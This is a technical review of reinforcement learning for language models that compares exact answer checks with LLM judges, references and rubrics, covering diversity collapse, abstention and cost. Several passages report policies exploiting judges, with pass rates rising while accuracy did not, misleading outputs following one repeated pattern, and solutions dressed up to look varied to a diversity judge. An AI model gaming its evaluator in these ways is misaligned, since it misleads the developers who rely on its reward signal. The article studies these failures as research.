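where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy thus multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales.

With an exact yes-or-no check, every correct response has the same multiplier, exp(1/β), and every wrong response has a multiplier of 1. If β is 0.5, exp(1/β) is 7.39. For a policy that starts out right 20% of the time, the correct responses weigh 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and the wrong ones 0.8, so accuracy rises to 1.48/2.28, or about 65%. The correct responses keep their proportions to one another, so a method that appeared in a quarter of the correct solutions before training still appears in a quarter of them afterwards.

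Graded scores change those proportions. Two equally likely correct responses that score 0.9 and 0.6 end up in a ratio of exp(0.3/β) to 1, which is 1.8 to 1 if β is 0.5 and 20 to 1 if β is 0.1. This can happen even when the judge is given the correct answer, if the reward is the judge's confidence that the response matches it.

The table applies the formula to four kinds of response, with β = 0.5. The lenient judge accepts everything except untidy wrong answers. The grading judge scores the four kinds 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0, in the order shown.

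| Response | Before training | Exact check | Lenient judge | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, elaborate | 10% | 32% | 13% | 18% |
| Correct, plain | 10% | 32% | 13% | 10% |
| Wrong, neat | 52% | 23% | 69% | 63% |
| Wrong, untidy | 28% | 12% | 5% | 8% |

Training with the lenient judge reinforces the wrong responses it accepts as much as the right ones. The judge accepts 72% of the starting model's responses, and only 28% of those are correct, so the best policy for this judge can't be right more than 28% of the time, however small β becomes. In Zhou's main experiment, where the judge had similar error rates before training, accuracy didn't rise.

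The same β can have very different effects on different prompts. Dymetman (2026) calculates in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that reaching 90% accuracy takes a β of 0.23 if the policy starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. GRPO changes these figures because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The division still treats all correct responses alike.

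As β approaches zero, the best policy for an exact check approaches the starting model with its wrong responses removed. In theory, a developer could therefore reach near-perfect accuracy and keep all of the starting model's correct methods.

### Why real training narrows outputs further

A policy learns only from the responses it samples. Suppose 19% of its responses solve a problem with algebra and 1% solve it with a diagram. A group of eight responses will include an algebraic solution 81% of the time, but a diagram only 8% of the time. Most updates therefore reinforce algebra alone, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, the diagram tends to become less likely.

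The common method would pull ahead even with unlimited samples. If each response has its own adjustable score, and there is no penalty, a gradient step changes the ratio of two correct responses at the rate

change in log(π_1/π_2) ∝ (π_1 − π_2)(1 − a)

where a is the average reward. With algebra at 19%, the diagram at 1% and an average reward of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144. It stays positive until every response is correct, so algebra's lead keeps growing. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) studies this kind of collapse by following the total probability of two groups of responses during training.

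A penalty for departing from the original model would eventually restore the original proportions among correct responses, but developers often make it very small or leave it out. Without it, a policy that always writes the same correct response receives the same reward as one that writes a hundred different correct responses. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that variety keeps declining without the penalty. The penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy, and it can limit how much an initially weak policy improves.

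Dymetman points to another obstacle. A language model may be unable to drop all its wrong responses while keeping the correct ones in their original proportions. In one example, three of five possible responses are correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps those three in proportion. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same response 88% of the time. With these numbers, the second policy scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.064, because five points of accuracy then outweigh the penalty for lost variety. DeepSeek's researchers used 0.04. A perfectly accurate policy that kept the proportions would score higher than both, but the model may be unable to achieve it.

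Dymetman also trained a tiny model to show this. It generated sequences of three symbols, choosing each symbol based only on the one before it. A sequence was correct if its first and last symbols matched. With β at 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences. The argument is less certain for large language models, since nobody can calculate exactly which distributions they can represent.

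*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that the usual form of the penalty pushes a policy toward a single likely solution. The formula for the best policy shows that this claim is too strong for an exact check, because the penalty favors keeping all the correct responses if the model can. But the paper's remedy fits Dymetman's explanation. The remedy reverses the direction of the divergence, so that it averages over the starting model's responses instead of the policy's. The penalty then rises steeply if the policy stops writing something that the starting model writes.

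### How much variety disappears

Researchers often measure variety with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50% while pass@64 falls to 50%.

Real models show a milder version of this. In *The Choice of Divergence*, policies trained on verifiable rewards, with either the usual penalty or none, declined in pass@k and solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Dymetman cites work by Yue and colleagues (2025) and others in which trained models sometimes did worse than their starting models when both had many attempts.

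Language models were losing variety in their outputs before verifiable rewards were introduced. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's responses more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) cite that result in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and try to identify which stage of training causes the loss.

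The study covered 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the model from each stage of training. The "Think" and "Instruct" versions learned first by imitating written examples, then from preference pairs with DPO, and finally from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no penalty. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and used sentence embeddings to measure how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the average change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's level.

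| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

On average, imitation removed far more variety than reinforcement learning did. The Think version had learned from the written reasoning of only two other models, which may explain its larger loss. But the losses differed greatly between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the original variety in the Instruct version.

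RL-Zero's good result is weak evidence that exact checks preserve variety, because these versions also learned less, and a policy that hardly changes will keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero versions answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the original model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also compared RL-Zero versions trained with different kinds of reward. The version rewarded for following checkable instructions kept 99% of the original variety, the one rewarded for writing programs that ran correctly kept 88%, and the mathematics version fell in between. They infer that more specific rewards narrow outputs more. Since the versions also trained on different prompts, the difference could come from the tasks.

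### Variety among correct responses

Training is meant to remove wrong answers, so a fall in overall variety isn't always harmful. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Diversity* that entropy is misleading because a policy that writes many kinds of nonsense has high entropy. They propose measuring variety only among valid responses, and they built a training method on that measure. A change in entropy, such as the one ByteDance's researchers reported, can't by itself show whether a policy has lost correct methods.

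To separate the loss of mistakes from the loss of different correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct responses alone. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among correct responses. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems, and under 10% on another. Post-training therefore removed mostly mistakes on some tasks, but on others it also removed different correct responses.

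The range of outputs matters to a developer who samples several answers and takes the most common one. Majority voting over 16 samples raised the original model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, although Think had little room left to improve. On a set of programming problems, Think did better than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% vs. 81.2%) but worse over 16 attempts (95.7% vs. 98.2%). These measurements cover only final answers. The researchers removed Think's reasoning before comparing the responses, so its reasoning could have varied more than its answers did.

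The choice of measure can also hide a loss of diversity. On a creative writing task, Think's stories varied more in wording than the original model's but much less in meaning. A language model preferred Think's stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, so a developer who measured only quality and variety of wording would have missed the loss.

### When a judge supplies the reward

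Direct comparisons of pass@k under an exact check and a generative judge are hard to find. Mang and colleagues' experiment comes closest. Given many attempts per problem, their policy trained with a rubric judge solved more competition problems than the one trained on final answers alone, so training with a judge doesn't necessarily narrow the range of problems a policy can solve. But this judge had a rubric written for each problem, and training with a judge that lacks one might not work as well.

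Other judge rewards have led to a single repeated strategy. In a study at Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues found misleading outputs that all followed the same pattern. The formula predicts this if one kind of response scores higher than the rest, deservedly or not, and the penalty is small.

A developer could try to fix this by using a judge to reward variety directly. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tests this on mathematics, with a Qwen model judging during training whether the policy's solutions used different approaches. A GPT model that played no part in training also judged the results. GPT's judgments showed more variety than Qwen's for the untrained policy and one trained with ordinary GRPO, but less for every policy trained on Qwen's judgments. The reward for variety was as open to hacking as a reward for correctness, since the policies had apparently learned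 to write solutions that looked different to Qwen while the underlying approaches, as judged by GPT, were converging.

A single reference response can also narrow outputs. If a judge scores wedding toasts by how closely they resemble one that opens with a childhood anecdote, training will favor anecdotes over equally good jokes. How much outputs narrow depends on what the judge compares. Jiang and colleagues, whose method rewards keywords from a reference, measured the overlap in wording among five responses to the same prompt, with higher scores meaning more repetition. The policy trained with references scored 24.0, compared with 23.9 for one trained with a scalar reward model and 23.7 for an instruction-tuned model with neither kind of training. So the references did little to reduce variety in wording. This result doesn't show whether the responses became more alike in meaning, as Think's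 stories did.

### Rewarding resemblance to many references

A developer with many good examples can instead reward the policy for writing responses that could plausibly belong among them. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) does this with Reinforced Adversarial Learning, which trains a policy and a judge at the same time. The judge sees a prompt and one answer, but not the policy's reasoning, and learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers. The policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to the answer being a reference answer, and GRPO updates the policy.

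If a perfect judge trained on equal numbers of both, its probability for an answer y would be

D(y) = p_ref(y) / (p_ref(y) + π(y))

where p_ref(y) is the answer's share of the references and π(y) its share of the policy's output. Suppose a topic appears in 10% of the references but 90% of the policy's answers. Its reward is then 0.1. A topic that appears in 30% of the references but only 5% of the policy's answers earns 0.86. The reward for any kind of answer falls as the policy overuses it, which pushes the policy toward the full spread of the references. A judge that never changes exerts no such pressure.

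Bou and colleagues tested this by giving a policy the same instruction every time, to write a plausible abstract for a research paper. The references were 5,000 biomedical abstracts, but the prompt didn't mention biomedicine. When a 14-billion-parameter judge was trained alongside the policy, the policy came to write almost only biomedical abstracts. The variety of its abstracts fell at first and then recovered to about its original level.

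For comparison, the researchers trained another policy with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge. Haiku compared each generated abstract with a randomly chosen real one and labeled one of them as real. The prompt specified that the real abstracts were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, though their wording varied.

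Providing a real reference therefore didn't stop the policy from settling on one theme that Haiku kept accepting. The experiment doesn't prove that training the judge caused the difference, though, because the two judges were different models and only one compared abstracts in pairs. A fixed copy of the 14-billion-parameter judge would have been a better control.

The researchers also tried the method on three tasks with exact answers, using the answers only to measure the results. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, writing a short program that combines given numbers to reach a target, and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. The table shows scores out of 100.

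| Reward or training method | Multiplication | Reaching a target | Molecular formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Adversarial, judge the same size as the policy | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| Adversarial, larger judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |
| Imitation of the reference answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |

The larger judges matched the exact check on the first two tasks, where their small leads were within the margin of error, and beat it on the third. One possible reason is that the exact check gives no signal when all eight attempts are wrong, while the judge can still score some wrong formulas higher than others. The comparison somewhat favors the adversarial method, because Bou and colleagues trained its policies for longer than the exact-check ones. The judge on the second task also had 32 billion parameters, while the policy had 1.7 billion. Imitation was far better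 than either kind of reinforcement learning on the third task but almost useless for multiplication, where the policy needs to work through steps missing from the reference answers.

In the last experiment, the policy wrote abstracts for U.S. National Institutes of Health grant proposals, given only their titles. People who had or were studying for a biomedical doctorate saw each generated abstract beside the real one and tried to identify which was generated. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the policy before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Five language models chose wrongly 35% of the time for the trained policy's abstracts and almost never for the other systems' abstracts.

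In this task, an abstract's resemblance to a real one is a poor measure of its truth, because a convincing grant abstract reports preliminary findings and a policy given only a title must invent them. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Training with an exact check can almost eliminate a useful response, "I don't know". If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a policy with even a one-in-ten chance of being right has a higher expected reward if it guesses. A judge with a ground-truth reference usually creates the same incentive, since "I don't know" doesn't match the reference.

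One solution is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. If the policy's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this on GSM8K using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and saying "I don't know" had the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. Before training, it said "I don't know" to 2% of the test problems.

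| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | Share of "I don't know" after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | At least 99% (both runs) |

With a penalty of 2.93, the policy should at first have preferred to abstain, but it kept answering because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps. With the highest penalty, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering, and it abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A single penalty mostly moved the policy toward answering everything or abstaining on everything, rather than the ideal of abstaining only on hard problems. At 2.93, it was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had often failed before training and 1% of the others.

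The same problem arises when a program can check only one of two verdicts. Bottman and Oblomkov asked two small models whether programs contained bugs. "Correct" always earned a fixed reward, while "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that exposed the bug. When finding a bug earned slightly less on average than answering "correct", the models almost stopped reporting bugs. When it earned three times as much, they reported about 90% of the bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. The right balance between the two rewards depends on how often the model can find an input that exposes a bug, which changes during training.

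A judge could instead reward honest statements of confidence. Bottman and Oblomkov mention work by Damani and colleagues, who add a Brier score, a measure of how well stated confidence matches results, to the reward for correctness. For instance, the reward could be

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the policy states. If the policy has a 10% chance of being right, it earns 0.01 on average by saying 10% and −0.63 by saying 90%. It can still offer its best guess, but it earns most by admitting how uncertain it is. Another approach, by Song and colleagues, adds math problems that have no answer and rewards refusal only on those.

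All these rewards depend on the judge recognizing wrong answers. Before training, Zhou's reference-free judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. With such a judge, a policy with a 10% chance of being right would have its answer accepted 68% of the time. Even if it lost 2 points for each rejected answer, it would still score higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

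## Whether a reference produces a better-trained model

A reference makes most judges more accurate, but a more accurate judge does not always lead to a better policy. To test whether the reference itself helps, researchers need to train policies that differ only in whether the judge was given it. The RLLM study at Meta, by Whitehouse and colleagues, comes closest to this comparison.

### The same problems with and without answers

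The researchers selected 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers the symbolic checker math-verify can't reliably check. One asks for every real polynomial p that satisfies p(x² + 1) = p(x)² + 1. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on these problems with GRPO for up to 1,000 steps. A judge read each response, reasoned in writing, and returned 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The judge received the reference answer in one condition but not in the other, and its instructions were nearly the same in both.

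Some runs used Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-32B as the judge without further training. Others used two versions of the 32B model that the researchers had trained to judge, one with references and one without. For the judges' training data, Qwen3-1.7B, which would later be trained as the policy, generated 16 responses to each problem, and GPT-OSS-120B labeled each one correct or wrong. The researchers kept 18,774 examples, balanced between the two labels, and rewarded each judge when its verdict matched the label.

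GPT-OSS-120B had the reference answers when it wrote these labels. In one published example, it rejects a response for including a factor, a/L, that is missing from the reference. The trained judge that later worked without references had therefore learned from labels based on them, unlike the untrained judges. A developer with no reference answers couldn't have trained it this way.

The table shows each judge's accuracy on a separate set of responses and the score of the policy trained with it. The score is the policy's average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of competition problems.

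| Judge | Judge accuracy, no reference | Judge accuracy, with reference | Policy score, no reference | Policy score, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 56.6% | 70.6% | 38.84 | 40.70 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 70.3% | 87.1% | 41.88 | 41.16 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 81.1% | 92.4% | 43.41 | 43.24 |

The policy scored 35.20 before training and 35.67 after training with math-verify. The gain was small largely because the researchers had chosen problems that math-verify can't check. After training on 3,000 other problems that it can check, the policy scored 39.63 with math-verify, 41.18 with the trained judge without references, and 40.87 with the trained judge with references.

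These results suggest that a reference helps a weak judge but adds little to a strong one. The 1.7B judge performed close to chance without a reference, while the 32B judge could presumably solve many of the problems itself.

But judge accuracy alone can't explain the pattern. If the test responses were evenly split between correct and wrong, T − F is twice the accuracy minus 1. Under that assumption, the reference raised T − F from 0.13 to 0.41 for the 1.7B judge and from 0.41 to 0.74 for the untrained 32B judge. The increase was larger for the 32B judge, but its policy scored slightly lower.

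### Small differences and few problems

The judges' accuracies appear to come from only 100 responses, each judged eight times. The policies' scores are also uncertain because each competition has only a few dozen problems, and the tables give no margins of error for the averages.

Most of the benefit for the 1.7B judge comes from one benchmark, the 2024 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, where the policy scored 26.70 without references and 33.30 with them. These scores match 8/30 and 10/30 after rounding, and many other scores on that benchmark also match multiples of 1/30. One attempt at each of 30 problems would produce this pattern, although the paper describes averaging 16 attempts. Without this benchmark, the apparent advantage for weak judges nearly disappears. The reference then adds 0.7 points with the 1.7B judge, nothing with the untrained 32B judge, and 0.6 points with the trained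 32B judge.

Other comparisons in the study don't show a consistent advantage for weak judges either. The physics scores in the next table come from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, which contains a later version of the study. OctoThinker-8B is a Llama-based policy, and its score is an average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy and test | Judge | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
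| Qwen3-1.7B, physics | Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 17.84 | 16.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, physics | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 16.48 | 18.32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, physics | Qwen3-32B, trained | 18.75 | 19.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, competition problems, reasoning mode off | Qwen3-32B, trained | 31.30 | 28.29 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 15.08 | 15.08 |

In physics, references improved the policies trained by the stronger judges but not the one trained by the weakest. With OctoThinker, the weak judge trained an equally good policy with or without references. The fourth row tests the policies with reasoning mode off, as in training, and the policy whose judge had no references scored three points higher. The study therefore gives little support for a rule about which judges need references, but it does show that a judge can train a much better mathematics policy without seeing the answers.

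### A comparison with an answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran a similar test with the same policy model, Qwen3-1.7B. Their judge, built by their employer, FuturixAI, is based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and returns the probability that a response is correct, without writing any reasoning. They compared it with math-verify, which checked each response against a reference answer. The whole judge therefore changes between their two conditions, whereas Whitehouse and colleagues used a language model in both.

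The researchers trained the policy on 5,584 competition problems for 100 steps. In another experiment, they trained it for 50 steps on only the 1,758 hardest problems, which the starting model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500, a separate test set.

| Reward | Trained on all problems | Trained on hard problems only |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2 | 72.2 |
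| Random | 72.8 | not tested |
| Judge without references | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| Answer key with partial credit from the judge | not tested | 75.7 |

On the full set, training with the judge worked as well as training with the answer key (95% confidence interval for the difference, −1.75 to +1.50 points). The random reward added only 0.65 points, so most of the improvement came from the judge's verdicts. The RLLM study has no random-reward control, so it is hard to interpret the gain from its 1.7B judge, whose accuracy was close to chance.

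On the hard problems, the answer key's 1.2-point lead was not statistically significant. A likely cause is that the judge became overconfident. It gave responses an average 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were, and it gave only 65% of the correct ones at least a 50% chance.

For the hard problems, the reference-free reward also included partial credit, based on how much of a solution came before its first error. Adding this partial credit to the answer key gave the highest MATH500 score, though its 0.4-point lead over the answer key alone is well within the margin of error. During training with the combined reward, 42% to 51% of groups had no correct answer, but partial credit still gave them a training signal.

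The test used one training run per reward, and evaluating the same policy twice gave 74.85% and 73.90%. The judge's policy gained 3.3 points on 60 problems from the AIME competition, with 16 attempts at each, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Most differences between the RLLM policies trained with and without references are smaller than that.

### Why better verdicts can change so little

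In Agnihotri and Kapoor's full-set experiment, all eight responses were correct or all eight were wrong in 57% of groups. A more accurate judge can't help the policy choose a correct response over a wrong one in those groups. Whitehouse and colleagues give the same explanation for why training the 32B judge raised its accuracy by 11 points but improved the policy by less than two points.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a judge can rank the responses within a group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures the tie rate, which is the average share of response pairs in a group with equal rewards, and the uniformity rate, which is the share of groups in which all responses receive the same reward.

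### The gap in ability between judge and policy

Whitehouse and colleagues argue that the judge must be considerably more capable than the policy. When they trained the 1.7B judge on its own responses, its accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the policy trained with it scored 37.79, about one point lower than with the untrained judge. The same kind of training helped the 32B judge.

In one example, a policy had to find an interval guaranteed to contain the energy of a physical system. The problem supplied a calculated upper bound of −44.28 on the true energy, but the response gave −44.19 as the upper end of the interval. The small judge repeated the response's reasoning and accepted the interval. The large judge worked out the upper limit itself and rejected the response.

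A large gap helps but isn't essential. With the untrained 1.7B model as both judge and policy, the policy's score rose from 35.20 to 38.84. Qwen3-8B, judging its own responses, improved from 57.74 to 61.75, close to the 62.32 it reached with the trained 32B judge. The judge still had an advantage over a policy of the same size, because it could reason at length while the policy answered with its reasoning mode off.

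A judge's size is also a poor measure of its ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is almost five times as large as Qwen3-1.7B but was a worse judge for this purpose. The policy trained with it scored 35.67, barely above the starting model.

A reference can partly make up for a judge's lack of ability. In *ExpRL* (2026), a 4B judge's error rate on mathematics was 39% without a reference, 18% with a correct one and 50% with a wrong one. A 14B judge had nearly the same error rates without a reference and with a correct one. *ExpRL* also used the 4B judge to train an 8B policy, and concludes that a judge with a correct reference can be smaller than the policy. References made no such difference on coding problems, apparently because the judges relied on the code and the problem description.

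### Training the judge on the policy's own responses

A judge's training examples affect which mistakes it learns to recognize. Whitehouse and colleagues trained three copies of the 32B judge, all without references, on responses from different models. They then used each copy to train Qwen3-1.7B.

| Source of the judge's training responses | Policy score |
|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 41.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.08 |
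| Qwen3-8B | 40.41 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy itself | 43.41 |

Each of the three judges became more accurate on new responses from the model that supplied its training examples. But only the judge trained on the policy's own responses produced a better policy than the untrained judge did. A wrong solution from Qwen3-8B may fail at a subtle step, while Qwen3-1.7B makes cruder mistakes, so a judge trained on one model's responses may be poorly prepared to grade the other's.

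These differences also depend partly on the Harvard–MIT benchmark. Without it, the judge trained on the policy's responses leads the untrained judge by only 0.3 points, though it still leads the other two by 1.3. That judge's training examples came from the policy before the policy itself was trained, so they became less like the responses it was judging as the policy changed.

Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted their judge's probabilities using 1,024 labeled responses from four models other than the policy, then left the judge unchanged. Its probabilities stayed fairly accurate for the policy's responses throughout training on the full set of problems, but the same adjustment made them too high on the hard problems. The difficulty of the examples may therefore matter as much as which model wrote them.

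### Why some reference-free rewards failed

These successes seem to conflict with the experiments in which policies learned to exploit reference-free judges, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

| Study | Judge and policy | Judge's written reasoning | Policy accuracy | Length of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, main experiment | Same 4B model | At most 256 tokens | 21% | Two rounds | Pass rate rose, accuracy did not |
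| Liu and colleagues, smallest judges | 1.7B judge, open-ended tasks | None, or extended | No exact measure | Hundreds of steps | Both kinds of judge exploited |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | 32B judge, 1.7B policy | Extended | 10% on competition problems | Up to 1,000 steps | Accuracy rose |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, hard problems | 27B judge, 1.7B policy | None | 17% on training problems | 50 steps | Accuracy rose slightly |

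Low policy accuracy creates an opportunity for reward hacking but doesn't cause it by itself. The policies in the last two rows were wrong at least as often as Zhou's, yet both improved. The judges differed greatly in how often they accepted wrong answers. Zhou's accepted 65% before training, while Agnihotri and Kapoor's accepted only 9% to 10% throughout training on the hard problems. On the full set, the average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

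Written reasoning seems to help a judge, but it does not guarantee a good result and is not always necessary. Liu and colleagues found that, with 1.7-billion-parameter judges, policies gained reward faster when the judge did not reason, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B then fell very low. With reasoning judges, the scores peaked higher and still fell as training continued, though by less. Agnihotri and Kapoor's much larger judge worked without written reasoning, at least for short training runs.

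Those runs of 50 and 100 steps may have been too short to reveal hacking. At ByteDance, scores on creative tasks began to fall only after about step 2,100. Studies differ in responses per step and update size, so their step counts aren't directly comparable, but a short run gives a policy fewer chances to find the judge's mistakes.

The task also matters, because the mathematics results above come from tests with known answers, where a policy couldn't have improved its score by misleading the evaluator. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat, with the same model as judge and no references. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%. GPT-4o chose the winners, so the increase doesn't rule out the kind of misleading output that Liu and colleagues found.

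### How developers divide the work

Developers of large models usually combine several kinds of reward. The reports on DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025 describe using rules to check answers where possible and a language model to compare other answers with a reference.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still describes rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For tasks that are hard to check, it replaces scalar reward models trained on human preferences with a generative reward model, which evaluates responses to prompts that come with rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers.

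This arrangement keeps the judge up to date with the policy, but the two are equally capable. They also probably share blind spots, which was the problem in Zhou's experiment. Rubrics may help by giving the judge information that it wouldn't produce on its own. The DeepSeek developers claim that their judge scores responses very reliably and needs few human annotations, but they give no measurements with the claim. They also used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for different domains. They then used distillation to train the final model to imitate the specialists, instead of training it with a last round of mixed rewards.

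Other developers also use criteria and comparisons where no single answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 learned from its own pairwise comparisons of responses, guided by rubrics. For its successor, Kimi K3, an agentic judge writes a rubric and ranks responses in a tournament of paired comparisons. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 defined criteria for chat and role-play, such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues.

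The survey notes that developers often document these practices only partly. Their published descriptions show where they used references, rules or rubrics, but rarely include the comparisons needed to judge whether those choices produced better models. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that none of the DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 reports measures whether the judge's scores match the actual chance that a response is good.

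### The cost of references and judges

A developer needs only one reference per problem and can reuse it for every response and later training run, whereas a judge has to evaluate each new response. A full RLLM run of 1,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses to each, requires 256,000 verdicts. RLLM's judge had 32B parameters, about 19 times as many as the policy.

References can save money if they let a developer use a smaller judge. With references, the 1.7B judge produced a policy that scored 40.70, 1.2 points below the policy produced by the untrained 32B judge without references. Given the uncertainty in these scores, the smaller judge may have been just as good. If a rule-based checker can compare answers with the references, the developer may not need a judge at all.

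Training a specialized judge takes additional compute. Whitehouse and colleagues used 128 Nvidia H200 processors to train each 32B judge and 64 to train each policy, but they don't report how long the runs took, so the total compute is unknown. Training the judge also required reference answers for the problems behind its 18,774 examples. At 16 responses per problem, that means at least 1,174 references, which were needed even for the version that judged without them.

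The cost of a reference depends on what it has to contain. Shi and colleagues generated example responses cheaply with DeepSeek-V3, but ground-truth answers to hard problems need more care because they have to be correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor needed labels for only 1,024 responses, and found that about 100 were enough to adjust the judge's probabilities in their tests on fixed data. A developer working on unusually hard problems would probably need new labels for them.

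Comparing responses with one another takes more computation than scoring them separately. In the RLLM chat experiment, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 40.1% with separate scoring, 41.0% with the pivot method, and 43.9% when the judge compared every pair. Comparing every pair required four times as many verdicts as the pivot method.

Rubrics also multiply the computation if the judge evaluates each criterion separately. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation than having Qwen3-8B write a verdict on every criterion. The method leaves a judge model unchanged and trains a simple linear classifier to estimate the probability that a response meets each criterion. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge similarly saves computation by generating no text. It reads each question twice, with the answer options in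 opposite orders. The judge needed only one processor, and the policy ran on another.

With good rubrics, a larger judge may not be worth the extra cost. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares a 32B judge, a 235B judge and a commercial Claude Sonnet model on the same prompts and rubrics. The policies trained with each judge were of similar quality. The 235B judge less often gave every response in a group the same score. The Sonnet judge favored longer responses, so its policy hit the length limit more often.
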